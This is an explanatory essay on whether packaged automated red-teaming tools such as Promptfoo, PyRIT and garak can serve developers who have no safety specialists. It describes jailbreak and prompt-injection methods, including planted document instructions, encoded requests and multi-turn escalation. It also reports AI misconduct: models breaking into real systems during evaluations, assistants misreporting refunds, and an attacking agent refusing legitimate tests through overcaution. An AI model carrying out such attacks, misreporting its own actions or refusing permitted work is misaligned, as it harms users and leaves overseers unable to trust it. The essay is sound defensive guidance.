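# Automated red-teaming tools for developers without safety specialists, and whether they can replace expert red teams

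## What a red team does and what an automated test does

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its failures before somebody else does. The term came to artificial intelligence (AI) from computer security. A 2023 United States executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats this definition. The order lists flaws such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. But according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of these tests, or on how to assess them, so two companies that both report having red-teamed a product may have done quite different things.

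Automated red teaming means using software, usually another language model, to write the attacks, run them and score the results. Much of this work goes back to two papers from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers try to make a chatbot behave badly, and released 38,961 of the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the answers as offensive. The researchers presented this method as a complement to manual testing.

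Companies and open-source projects now package such software (Promptfoo is one example) so that a developer without red-team training can run it. A hypothetical but ordinary customer is a small travel agency with an assistant on its website. The assistant is a language model rented from a large provider. It answers questions using documents that staff upload, such as hotel terms and tour operators' brochures, and it can issue refunds of up to 200 euros without anyone's approval. The agency has one developer, and nobody there has tested an AI system for safety.

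### Targets, threat models and two kinds of attack

The system under test is the target. A threat model states who might attack the target or be harmed through it, what those people can control, and what counts as a failure. The agency could write several. In one, a customer with no claim to a refund tries to talk the assistant into paying, using only the chat window. In another, a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a brochure that he expects the staff to upload. A third might have no attacker, only a traveller who asks about cancellation, gets a confident wrong answer and loses her fare. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, who do red-teaming at Microsoft, treat such accidents as part of the job in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They add that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when someone has worked to extract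 it.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid, such as a banned request presented as fiction. Prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads, like the supplier's brochure, that diverts the model from its task. It works because language models are poor at distinguishing their owner's instructions from the text they are supposed to process. Usage varies. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, call the brochure case "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" alone for malicious instructions disguised as harmless input. The customer who wants a refund may need neither technique, because a sad story might be enough.

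### Why a tested model is not a tested application

Even if the provider has tested its model thoroughly, that gives the agency only limited reassurance, because the agency's application combines the model with instructions, documents and the power to move money. The documents give attackers a way in that the model alone did not have, and the refund function gives them money to steal. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the stakes depend on the application. The same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the records is clearly more dangerous.

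Testing the model alone can overstate or understate a product's risk. The product's filters may stop an attack that works on the model. But testers who look only at the model will miss weaknesses in the software around it. In one video-processing product, for example, the Microsoft team found the vulnerability in an outdated media component, not in the model.

Testing an application also requires evidence of what it did, which the chat may not show. An assistant can say a refund is on its way when nobody has been paid, or send money without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate program to check what the application did in each of its 46 attack scenarios, which are built around ten open-source applications. In the online shop, the attacker plays a third-party seller who can post a product review and wants the buyer's assistant to email him customer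 data. The attack counts only if real customer data appears in the outgoing mail. A travel agency would similarly need to check its payment records.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that when a red-teaming service finds nothing, either the application resisted the attacks or the service never tested the weakness, and the report alone may not show which. A test that timed out, for example, does not show that the application defended itself. If the tool could not upload a brochure to the agency's system, its results cannot show whether the system would follow instructions planted in one.

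### Judges and success rates

The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model with grading instructions. Most test reports begin with the attack success rate, which is calculated from the judge's decisions.

There are two ways to calculate the attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define it as the proportion of attempts that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates tend to count goals instead, such as "obtain an undue refund", and that a goal can count as met when any one of many attempts at it succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.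 With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%, so the same assistant facing the same attack could get a rate of 1% by attempts or 98% by goals.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. One attack method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses for each goal, while the other scored 31% with a single response per goal. The original study concluded that the first method was more effective, but the scores could not show this because the methods had such different numbers of tries. For the travel agency, the goal-based count is probably more relevant, since a fraudster can keep retrying without penalty, though this would change if the agency locked accounts after a few failed requests. Either way, the developer needs to know what the tool counted and how many tries it allowed.

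### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Red teaming is easy to confuse with benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs and a fixed scoring method. It makes models easy to compare, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that it can only measure harms somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can find new ones. Their example of a new harm began with a model's growing ability to persuade. The team connected the model to speech software and showed that the combination could run a telephone-style scam from end to end.

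In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) contrasts this with red teaming, which begins by modelling an adversary and mapping the weaknesses they could exploit. In practice the two overlap, and some organisations include penetration testing in what they call AI red teaming. An audit compares an organisation's records and controls with a stated standard, and the auditor may read red-team results without attacking anything. At the agency, an auditor might check who approved the 200-euro limit, while a penetration tester would try to reach the payment server.

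Some packaged red-teaming tools closely resemble benchmarks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 23 red-teaming resources and placed the testing tools on a range from benchmark-style tools, which send ready-made prompts through a fixed process, to harnesses, which supply the machinery but leave the team to write its own tests. Benchmark-style tools are more convenient, so a developer without specialist help may buy a tool sold as red teaming that is closer to a benchmark.

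### The tasks in an expert exercise

An expert exercise involves more than attacking. The table divides it into seven tasks and marks the part that software performs.

| Task | At the travel agency | Who does it in an automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Deciding that undue refunds and leaked bookings matter more than rude jokes | A person, or the tool's default list |
| Modelling attackers | Working out who could gain, and whether they can reach the chat, the brochures or both | A person, or the tool's built-in assumptions |
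| Inventing attacks | Wording the requests and writing the planted instructions | Software |
| Running attacks | Holding hundreds of conversations, with repeats | Software |
| Judging results | Deciding whether a reply broke a rule and whether money moved | Software for most text; payments need access to the records |
| Ranking severity | Weighing a lost 200 euros against a leaked passport number | Software can attach a general score; a person has to know the business |
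| Advising on repair | Lowering the limit, requiring approval, changing the instructions | A person; software can repeat the attacks afterwards |

Software is strongest at the tasks in the middle of the table. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a human tester sets an objective, one model writes probing inputs, the target answers and a judge model assesses the answers. In many systems the assessment goes back to the attacking model, which revises its input and tries again. Newer tools also automate the technical set-up. In the workflow that *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes for the Dreadnode service, an operator types a request in ordinary language, and an AI agent configures the attack, writes the script, runs it and summarises the results. This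 removes a good deal of the programming but less of the need for expertise, since the sample request already names the attack method, the target, the goal and the number of rounds, and the travel agency's developer would not know which attack method to name.

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge replies well on simple questions, such as whether they contain hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team brought in subject experts.

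People still have to choose which harms to test for, even when everything after that is automated. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage that could occur and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the initial instructions matter. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, varied only the written instructions, and generated 22,500 attacks against five open-weights models. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. These factors are rough, because the study used only three areas of harm, five targets and a single automated judge. Feffer and colleagues argue from them that a test cannot certify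 the absence of a harm that nobody included in its instructions, and this argument does not depend on the exact figures.

Tests also need to fit the product. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, for which probes unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate. Testing whether a travel assistant refuses to discuss weapons does little to check for the failures its owner should worry about.

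Organizations differ on whether the work at the end of the table, fixing the failures, belongs to the red team. Ganguli and colleagues included updating the model in their definition of red teaming. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and separately resourced product teams develop the fixes. The travel agency has no such product team, so a list of failures without advice leaves the fixes to the one developer who built the assistant. Software can at least help her test later versions. The process in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ends by turning each discovered attack into a test that every new version must pass, and a machine is better suited than a person to running the same tests repeatedly.

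### The threat model inside the tool

If the developer skips the first two tasks, the people who built the tool have already done them for her. CSET's central observation is that a tool's technical features (the formats it accepts, the data it comes with, how far it automates, what its users see) amount to a built-in threat model. CSET compares this with testing a bank vault, where the equipment a team is given largely determines which weaknesses it can find. A team with lockpicks and rope can imitate a burglar, and a team with personnel files can imitate a con artist who talks an employee into opening the door.

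The mismatch can be hard to see from the results. A tool that plants instructions to make an office assistant leak confidential email will not show whether the same assistant might damage the company's systems on its own, with no attacker present. A tool that only types into the travel agency's chat window cannot test the brochures, so its clean report would be accurate but would not cover them. Harnesses let a team change these assumptions, but CSET notes that doing so takes code and test data, and that non-technical teams may have to accept whatever threat model the tool's developers provided. Those teams are also the most likely to want a packaged tool.

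### Three meanings of "replace"

Whether such a tool can replace an expert red team depends on which of three things "replace" means.

Replacing a red team can mean having a tool do the labour in an exercise that experts still lead. This already happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, moved their operations from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support, and they warn against using it to remove people from the process. A tool used this way should be judged by how much time it saves the experts and whether they find as much as before.

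"Replace" can also mean testing a system that no expert would have tested. The travel agency is in this situation, so the right comparison is with no test at all. Finding one real vulnerability that the developer then fixes is enough to make a tool better than nothing. But the tool could still leave the agency worse off if it found no problems and the owner therefore raised the refund limit to 2,000 euros. That would be false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the test does not justify.

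The strongest claim is that a tool can replace an expert test that would otherwise take place, as when a bank cancels its outside red team and buys a licence. The tool then has to match what those experts would have found, including harms that nobody had listed. How hard that is depends partly on who the testers are. Ganguli and colleagues used crowdworkers, and *Reality Check* (2025) describes public exercises whose participants need no experience of adversarial testing and may notice cultural or linguistic failures that specialists overlook. Beating a crowd on volume would not show that a tool can match a security researcher who has spent a week with the bank's payment system. Success as an expert's assistant would not show this either, because the expert has already chosen the harms and modelled the attackers.

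## The case for giving developers ready-made safety tests

The case for giving a packaged tool to a developer like the travel agency's, who would otherwise run no such test, has five premises:

1. Many organisations deploy AI applications, and few of them have red-team staff.
2. An application's failures depend on how its owner uses it, so the model maker's tests do not cover them.
3. Routine testing can find a useful share of these failures.
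4. Developers will understand what a tool finds and will repair it.
5. The tools help developers more than they help attackers.

There is fairly good evidence that testing is rare and that risks depend on the application. The evidence is weakest on whether developers will fix the problems they find.

### How many deployers test

Survey figures on how many organisations test their AI systems vary widely, mostly because "testing" can mean different things. In IANS's survey of 113 chief information security officers, *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 16% said their organisation used red teaming or adversarial testing designed for AI. About 71% had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, although two thirds had a separate AI policy. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported having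 a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but such a process could consist of sending the supplier a questionnaire.

Several other figures come from companies that sell security products or testing and benefit from low numbers. SandboxAQ surveyed over 100 senior security leaders and found that 28% of organisations had completed a full AI-specific security assessment, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025). The testing company Applause surveyed more than 4,400 people and found that only a third of organisations used rigorous methods such as red teaming, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports the lowest figure, that 6% of education organisations had red-teamed their AI. That survey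 covered 225 people across ten industries, so if each industry had a similar number of respondents, the 6% is one or two people.

Businesses like the travel agency are probably missing from most of these samples, since they have no chief security officer to answer the questions. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) does include very small firms. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that only 24% of that group had any cyber security practices for managing AI's risks. Some of the rest were only considering AI and had nothing to test yet, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that a third had no plans to introduce such practices.

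A shortage of staff is only one possible reason for the lack of testing. Half the respondents to Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* named a lack of in-house expertise as a top barrier to securing AI, which fits this explanation (although Pentera is another vendor). But 37% of the officers in the IANS survey said that adversarial testing was not currently a priority. An easier tool helps an organisation that wants to test but does not know how, and does much less for one that has no interest in testing, unless the tool is so cheap and quick that the developer runs it anyway.

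### What a test costs

Some tools are free to download, though users still pay for the language models that write and judge the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* lists Promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak among the open-source frameworks. Among commercial products, *HiltLock AI Red-teaming* costs $500 per run, plus computing costs, according to its AWS Marketplace listing. Gray Swan offers a free trial of its automated service, then charges by use.

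Prices for expert work are harder to find. Zealynx, which sells AI audits by experienced red teamers, prices each job by the number of tools and agents in the system and the depth of the test. Aona AI, another vendor, says a single engagement takes two to four weeks and costs AU$15,000 to AU$80,000. This is one company's estimate on a sales page, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, the cheapest engagement costs as much as several dozen of the agency's 200-euro refunds, compared with two or three for a $500 run. A small business could reasonably decline to pay for such an engagement before it had lost any money.

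Neither price includes the time of the organisation's own staff, which can be the larger cost.

### What the Singapore pilot found about context

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how people test AI applications in practice. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed applications and 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve served an organisation's own specialists or staff, and five served the public. The pilot required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model underneath it, and the application had to be live or in preparation for launch.

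Each deployer first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common choice, selected for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were selected for nine each, and security for three. The specific concerns varied by business. Checkmate, which runs a service that checks suspicious messages, worried that attackers could make it label a scam as genuine. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there. Changi General Hospital, whose application summarises medical reports, worried about wrong facts and wrong recommendations for individual patients. A standard score for summary quality may give every claim in a report equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary that gives the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if everything else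 in it is correct.

The companies that made the underlying models could hardly have tested for these failures, because they didn't have the hospital's reports or know which topics Fourtitude's customers would find offensive. Standard benchmarks had the same limitation. Testers used them on five applications, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications, built or collected special test data for nine, and attacked seven. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) also considers standard benchmarks a possible starting point, but one that rarely covers a whole system comprehensively.

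This is good evidence that risks depend on the application, but it does not show how often the applications failed, because the Foundation did not ask to see the test results.

The pilot also complicates the case for ready-made tests, because if risks depend so much on context, a test written in advance will often fit badly. For 13 of the 17 applications, participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and they spent so much of that time deciding what to test and how that most of the tests were small. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". The Foundation concluded that human experts have a critical role at every stage.

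However, many of the experts it has in mind know the business, like the medical practitioner who advised at Changi General Hospital, and don't need to know how to attack software. The travel agency's staff, for example, know which refunds are legitimate and which cancellation terms customers tend to misread, but they have no way to turn that knowledge into tests. The Foundation found that non-technical users often have no user-friendly tools for taking part. A packaged tool could help if it prompted the staff with the right questions. It would also have to do more than simulate attacks, because five times as many of the pilot's deployers worried about inaccuracy as about security. Participants wanted more of the technical work automated, and Singapore followed the pilot with a Starter Kit of voluntary testing guidelines.

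### What routine testing can find

A tool is more likely to find a failure that occurs often. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred test cases. That many will very probably reveal a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, but 300 independent tests have only a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.01%.

In a guest essay in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That estimate is too low, because 10,000 independent tests give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The higher number strengthens his argument that brute force is impractical for rare failures. Routine testing is better suited to common failures, which are also the ones the agency's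 ordinary customers are most likely to encounter.

These figures assume that the tests resemble a random sample of conversations. An attacking tool, like a human attacker, deliberately searches for rare failures, so it can have better odds of finding one than a random sample would. It can also make many attempts. Help Net Security reports that Dreadnode's agent, operated by one person, ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in roughly three hours. But Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, and the agent attacked the model alone, not a finished product.

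The consultancy BCG gives an example closer to the travel agency. One client tested a chatbot that handled personnel requests from a workforce of 26,000, both by hand and with BCG's toolkit, ARTKIT. The toolkit's tests found that the chatbot gave nonsensical answers to well-meant questions and that its safety filters were so strict that it refused harmless requests. The client then improved the answers and adjusted the filters. BCG is describing its own product, and the client had a consultancy to help, so the example cannot show how a lone developer would have fared. But finding these faults didn't require an ingenious attack, so a developer with a good set of ordinary questions could plausibly have found them too. Without any tests, the client might have learned of them from its employees.

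### Whether developers repair what a tool finds

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had finished the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem meant expensive rework, which managers often resisted.

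One interviewee's team found it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system. The team had also generated fake disaster reports. The leadership at first considered using these for promotion on social media, but later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defending team could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. Another interviewee remembered his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the defenders should be allowed to win. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant.

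These red teamers were describing their employers and clients, and some of their difficulties would not arise at the travel agency. Its developer has no rival team to embarrass, and she can change the assistant herself. She could also run a tool from the first week of development, when changes are easier, which is why Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development. But she still has a launch date, and nobody outside the project will ask what became of the findings. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model become predictable, because they look for faults along the same lines. The agency's developer is likely to have this problem badly because she is attacking her own work, and a tool with attacks written by other people could help.

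Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools. Complaints included inaccuracy, poor performance and a bad fit with their needs. The red teamers could test manually instead, but the agency's developer lacks that skill and may find it hard to tell a real vulnerability from a mistake by the scoring software.

A large number of findings can also be a problem. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard showing 232 critical findings for security. Somebody has to decide which findings to fix, which to accept as known risks and which to discard. At 15 minutes each, checking 232 findings would take 58 hours. So a tool can spare developers from learning how to attack a system, but they may still need experience to sort its findings.

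Ren and colleagues cite two studies of other aids for non-specialists, with mixed results. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to apply one-size-fits-all fairness toolkits to their own projects, while Dominique and colleagues found that prompt templates improved the performance of non-expert red teamers. The second result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether anyone fixes the failures that red teamers find. Adrian Sanabria, a security specialist quoted by IANS, thinks that red teaming an organisation's own AI takes a lot of custom work, which the organisation should then automate so that the tests run at every deployment, as code tests do. This would suit developers, who are used to fixing code when a test fails, but somebody still has to do the custom work first.

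The repair rate can determine whether a test saves money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $500 run has an even chance of finding a failure that would cost the agency 5,000 euros. If the developer repairs half of the failures she finds, the test saves 1,250 euros on average, well above the price of the run, though the cost of her time could use up much of the difference. If she repairs only a tenth, it saves 250 euros on average and the agency loses money, even before counting any harm from false assurance.

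### Whether the tools help attackers more

The dual-use objection is that software for attacking one's own product can also attack other people's. If a company makes its tool so simple that the travel agency's developer needs no training, a fraudster needs no training either. The fraudster also has the easier task, because he needs only one attack that works, while she has to deal with all of them. The tool protects only those who run it and fix what it finds, so organisations that do not prioritise testing would face more attacks and get none of the benefit.

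Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-authored the Dreadnode paper and co-created PyRIT, told Help Net Security that the underlying techniques are already public. He thinks the larger risk is that defenders will fail to probe their systems before attackers do. His argument is strong for determined attackers, since anyone willing to spend a week can read the research and download the frameworks that professionals use. Withholding packaged tools would barely slow them down, and it would leave the agency's developer with nothing.

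This reply is weaker for casual attackers. A published technique is of little use to someone who cannot turn it into working code, combine it with others and run it many times. Dheekonda acknowledges that assembling attacks used to require scripting expertise and now takes less effort. Easier tools therefore let more people attack, even if they add nothing to what experts already know. A casual attacker might choose a target like the agency, which has modest payouts and weak defences and might not notice the attack. Even among the organisations in the IANS survey, which have security chiefs, only 31% logged and monitored prompts and 19% had defences against prompt injection.

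The developer has some advantages over the attacker. She can test before launch, as often as she likes, with the documents and payment records in front of her. The attacker has to work through the chat window or plant a document and hope that the staff upload it. If developers use these advantages and repair what they find, wider access seems likely to do more good than harm for attacks on ordinary business applications. Dheekonda gives no count of attacks prevented or enabled by such tools, so this is a judgement about incentives and could be wrong.

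The objection is more serious for tools that extract dangerous information from general-purpose models. Dreadnode published outputs from Llama Scout that included steps for chemical synthesis and code for loading malicious software, and Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated the disclosure with Meta. Material like this could help someone harm people who have never used the product. But keeping a general-purpose model from producing it is mainly the model maker's job, so toolmakers could reserve these tests for vetted specialists, and ordinary developers would lose very little.

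Relying on the attacking model to refuse such work is less promising. Dheekonda has seen Dreadnode's agent refuse to assemble legitimate tests because its underlying model misclassified the operator's goal as harmful. The company therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to write and judge the attacks in the Llama Scout study. An attacker can also switch models, but a developer without red-team experience may accept the refusal and leave the test out.

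## How a packaged tool turns a description of a product into a report

Suppose the travel agency's developer tests the assistant with Promptfoo, a popular open-source tool. She installs it on her own computer and runs a setup command that opens a form in her browser. The form asks how to reach the application, what the application is for, which kinds of failure to look for and which attack methods to use. She can accept the defaults for the last two. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the tool then writes several hundred attacks, sends them to the target and produces a report. The process takes three or four commands, but the report's value depends heavily on what she enters in the form.

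### Connecting the assistant

The developer first has to specify how the tool sends a message to the assistant and which part of the response is the reply. If the assistant has a web address that accepts messages, a few lines of settings are enough. Otherwise she can write a short script that passes each attack to the assistant and returns its reply.

She could also skip the application and test only her written instructions on the rented model. This is easier, but it leaves out the uploaded documents and the refund function. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents that has its own red-teaming component, recommends testing the real agent with its tools connected.

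The tool grades whatever the connection returns, which by default is the assistant's text. That text may not show whether money moved, so the developer would want her script to look up the refund in the payment records and add the result to the output. Promptfoo puts no limit on what the script can do, but she has to think of this check herself.

### Keeping the test away from real customers

Promptfoo notes that the scanner can attack any address the developer's computer or network can reach, because it runs on her computer. If she enters the address of the live assistant, every successful refund attack could cost the agency up to 200 euros. A brochure with planted instructions could also stay in the document store and mislead a real customer a week later.

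The developer also can't rely on the assistant's own rules to contain the test, because the attacks are designed to make the assistant break those rules. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during security evaluations, in some cases because of mistakes in setting up the test environment.

It is safer to test a separate copy of the assistant with invented bookings, a payment service in test mode and network access only to the services the test needs. Before the full run, she should make one refund in the copy and check that the real account hasn't changed. The copy also needs the same instructions, documents and limits as the original, or she will be testing a different product.

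Invented bookings also avoid the risk of exposing customers' personal details to another company, since by default the tool sends the assistant's replies to an outside model for grading. The testing software can be a risk too. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) warns against putting the web version of Tencent's open-source tool on the public internet, because it has no login.

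OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers of its hosted service to submit only assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. The agency owns its assistant, but if it rents the booking system behind it, the developer should ask the supplier for permission before testing it.

### Describing the product and choosing the harms

The tool uses the description of the product's purpose twice, once to write the attacks and again to grade the replies. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* gives a detailed example for a healthcare assistant, listing its features, users and security measures, and the records it may and may not open. If the developer leaves the description out, the tool tries to infer the purpose from the assistant's written instructions. It cannot do this if it only exchanges messages with the finished application.

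"A travel assistant that answers questions and handles refunds" would be accurate but of little use for catching fraud, because it would give neither the attacking model nor the grader the rules for a legitimate refund. She needs to include the cancellation terms, the 200-euro limit and what a customer has to prove. She can also write separate descriptions for an anonymous visitor and a logged-in customer, and the tool will generate a set of tests for each.

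Next she selects the harms to test for. Each kind of failure has a plugin, a module that generates attacks of that kind. Promptfoo has dozens, covering subjects from chemical weapons to praise for a competitor. Several suit the agency, such as those for leaks between customers' sessions, invented facts and poisoned documents, but others, such as those for agents that write software, don't. Promptfoo's beginner's guide tells unsure users to keep the default selection, while its configuration guide recommends removing irrelevant plugins.

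No default selection can include the agency's refund rules, so the developer has to add them as a custom policy. One of Promptfoo's examples is close to what she needs. It forbids refunds outside the published return window unless the customer has a manager-approved exception code. Promptfoo advises limiting each policy to a single rule, naming any exceptions and including the pressure tactics that people are likely to try. The agency's staff have probably heard most of these tactics already, so they may do this part of red teaming better than a security specialist.

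### Writing, varying and adapting the attacks

By default, the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to write five tests per plugin, all in English. If one plain request in ten would get an undue refund, five independent requests have only a 41% chance of revealing the problem, while thirty have a 96% chance. The developer can raise the number of tests for the refund policy and lower it elsewhere. She can also add the languages her customers speak, which is worthwhile because many models have weaker protections outside English, according to Promptfoo. If the chat window limits message length, she can set the same limit for the attacks so that the tool doesn't report failures no customer could cause.

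The tool then varies the tests using what Promptfoo calls strategies. Some encode the text, for example in Morse code, because a model that learned its safety rules mainly from ordinary English may not recognise a forbidden request in another form. Others present the request as academic research. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* distinguishes changes that follow a fixed rule, which are fast and exactly repeatable, from changes that need a language model, which read more naturally. The second kind is probably more relevant to the travel agency, since a fraudster wants to persuade the assistant to pay and has little reason to encode the request.

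More elaborate methods use the target's replies to choose the next attempt. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a model proposes several versions of an attack, the software drops the least promising, and the model develops the rest. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, backing up when the target refuses.

Promptfoo's default settings include the unaltered tests, a combination of published jailbreak techniques, and an agent that tracks which kinds of attack work against the target. The defaults leave out the strategies it describes as multi-turn. This is a significant gap for the agency, because a customer who wants a refund they aren't owed is unlikely to give up after one message. The developer should switch on a multi-turn strategy, such as the one that simulates a mischievous user, and check that the connection keeps each conversation's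 messages together.

She should also check how many attacks ran. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* warns that its default model may refuse to play the attacker, and that these refusals appear as errors.

### From replies to a ranked report

A grader then decides whether each reply is a failure. By default, the grader is also an OpenAI model, which applies the plugin's criteria in light of the product's purpose. The developer can override those criteria with their own instructions and add examples of replies that should pass or fail.

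The agency's developer will need to do this. In one of Promptfoo's examples, the reply "I've booked your flight to Paris" is graded a failure because the assistant took an unauthorised action. That grade is correct for an assistant that only gives advice, but wrong for one that is supposed to book flights. Likewise, a grader that hasn't been given the agency's refund rules might mark every refund as a failure, or none of them. Graders make mistakes even with good instructions, so she should read the logged conversation before treating a finding as confirmed.

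The report groups failures by type and severity. In Promptfoo, each plugin has a preset severity, which the developer can change. Dreadnode's service bases severity on the type of goal and a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied. At 0.9 or above, it rates revealing the assistant's hidden instructions as critical, but a biased answer as only high. Neither scheme measures how much a failure would harm the business. The agency may not care if a customer reads instructions that mostly tell the assistant to be polite, but it may care a great deal if a newspaper reports a biased answer.

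Many tools also label findings using public frameworks. A common choice is the Top 10 for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its categories include prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more freedom to act than it should have. The labels make findings easier to discuss with an auditor or a large client. They can also confuse beginners, because OWASP counts direct manipulation by the user as prompt injection, so a jailbreak may carry that label.

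Dreadnode's software assigns the labels automatically, based on the type of goal and attack. If a category shows no failures, the tests selected for it found none, and the developer still has to check how many tests there were. Promptfoo includes every framework it supports unless the user filters them. The agency's report could therefore have headings for the European Union's AI Act and data protection law even though nobody has assessed whether the agency complies with either.

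### Repairing and running again

Suppose the tool finds that the assistant pays refunds it shouldn't to customers who claim a death in the family. Promptfoo's report suggests mitigations, which may include changing the instructions, adding safeguards or changing the design. The developer could tell the assistant to ask for evidence, or have the payment system check every refund against the booking before paying it. The second fix takes more work but is stronger, because nothing a customer says in the chat can change the booking.

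She then runs the test again. Promptfoo's retry strategy adds earlier failures to the new tests, and she can label each run with the version of the software it tested. Strands Agents also recommends keeping successful attacks for later runs, but warns that a pass is evidence and not a guarantee, because the tests are finite, a language model does the scoring and models vary in their answers. So she should repeat each old attack several times. She also needs new attacks, because an instruction that stops the bereavement story may not stop one involving a hospital.

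A repair can also make the assistant worse at its job. The easiest way to pass every refund test is to refuse all refunds. The agency could check for this by including a few dozen legitimate refund requests in each run. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes similar tests of whether an application has become too cautious to be helpful.

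### What each kind of package removes

Other tools, such as NVIDIA's scanner garak, come with ready-made probes and with detectors that examine the replies. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak to a team that has just launched an internal chatbot built on an open-weight model. The team wouldn't need to invent attacks, but it would have to use the command line. Agent Security Index recommends garak for scanning a model for jailbreaks, injection and leaks. Such a scan is useful if the travel agency is choosing a model, but the ready-made probes won't cover the agency's refund rules.

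PyRIT, Microsoft's programming framework, requires the most skill from its user. It offers multi-turn attacks, works with images, audio and video as well as text, and supports custom scoring. But the user has to write Python code, know which attacks suit the target and decide how to combine them. Microsoft's own red team can do all of this, while the agency's developer can probably only write the code. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent makes PyRIT's methods available through Azure, the company's cloud service, and OpenAI offers enterprise customers a managed service. Hosting removes much of the installation and upkeep, but the provider may need to reach the agency's test copy over the internet, which makes the copy harder to isolate.

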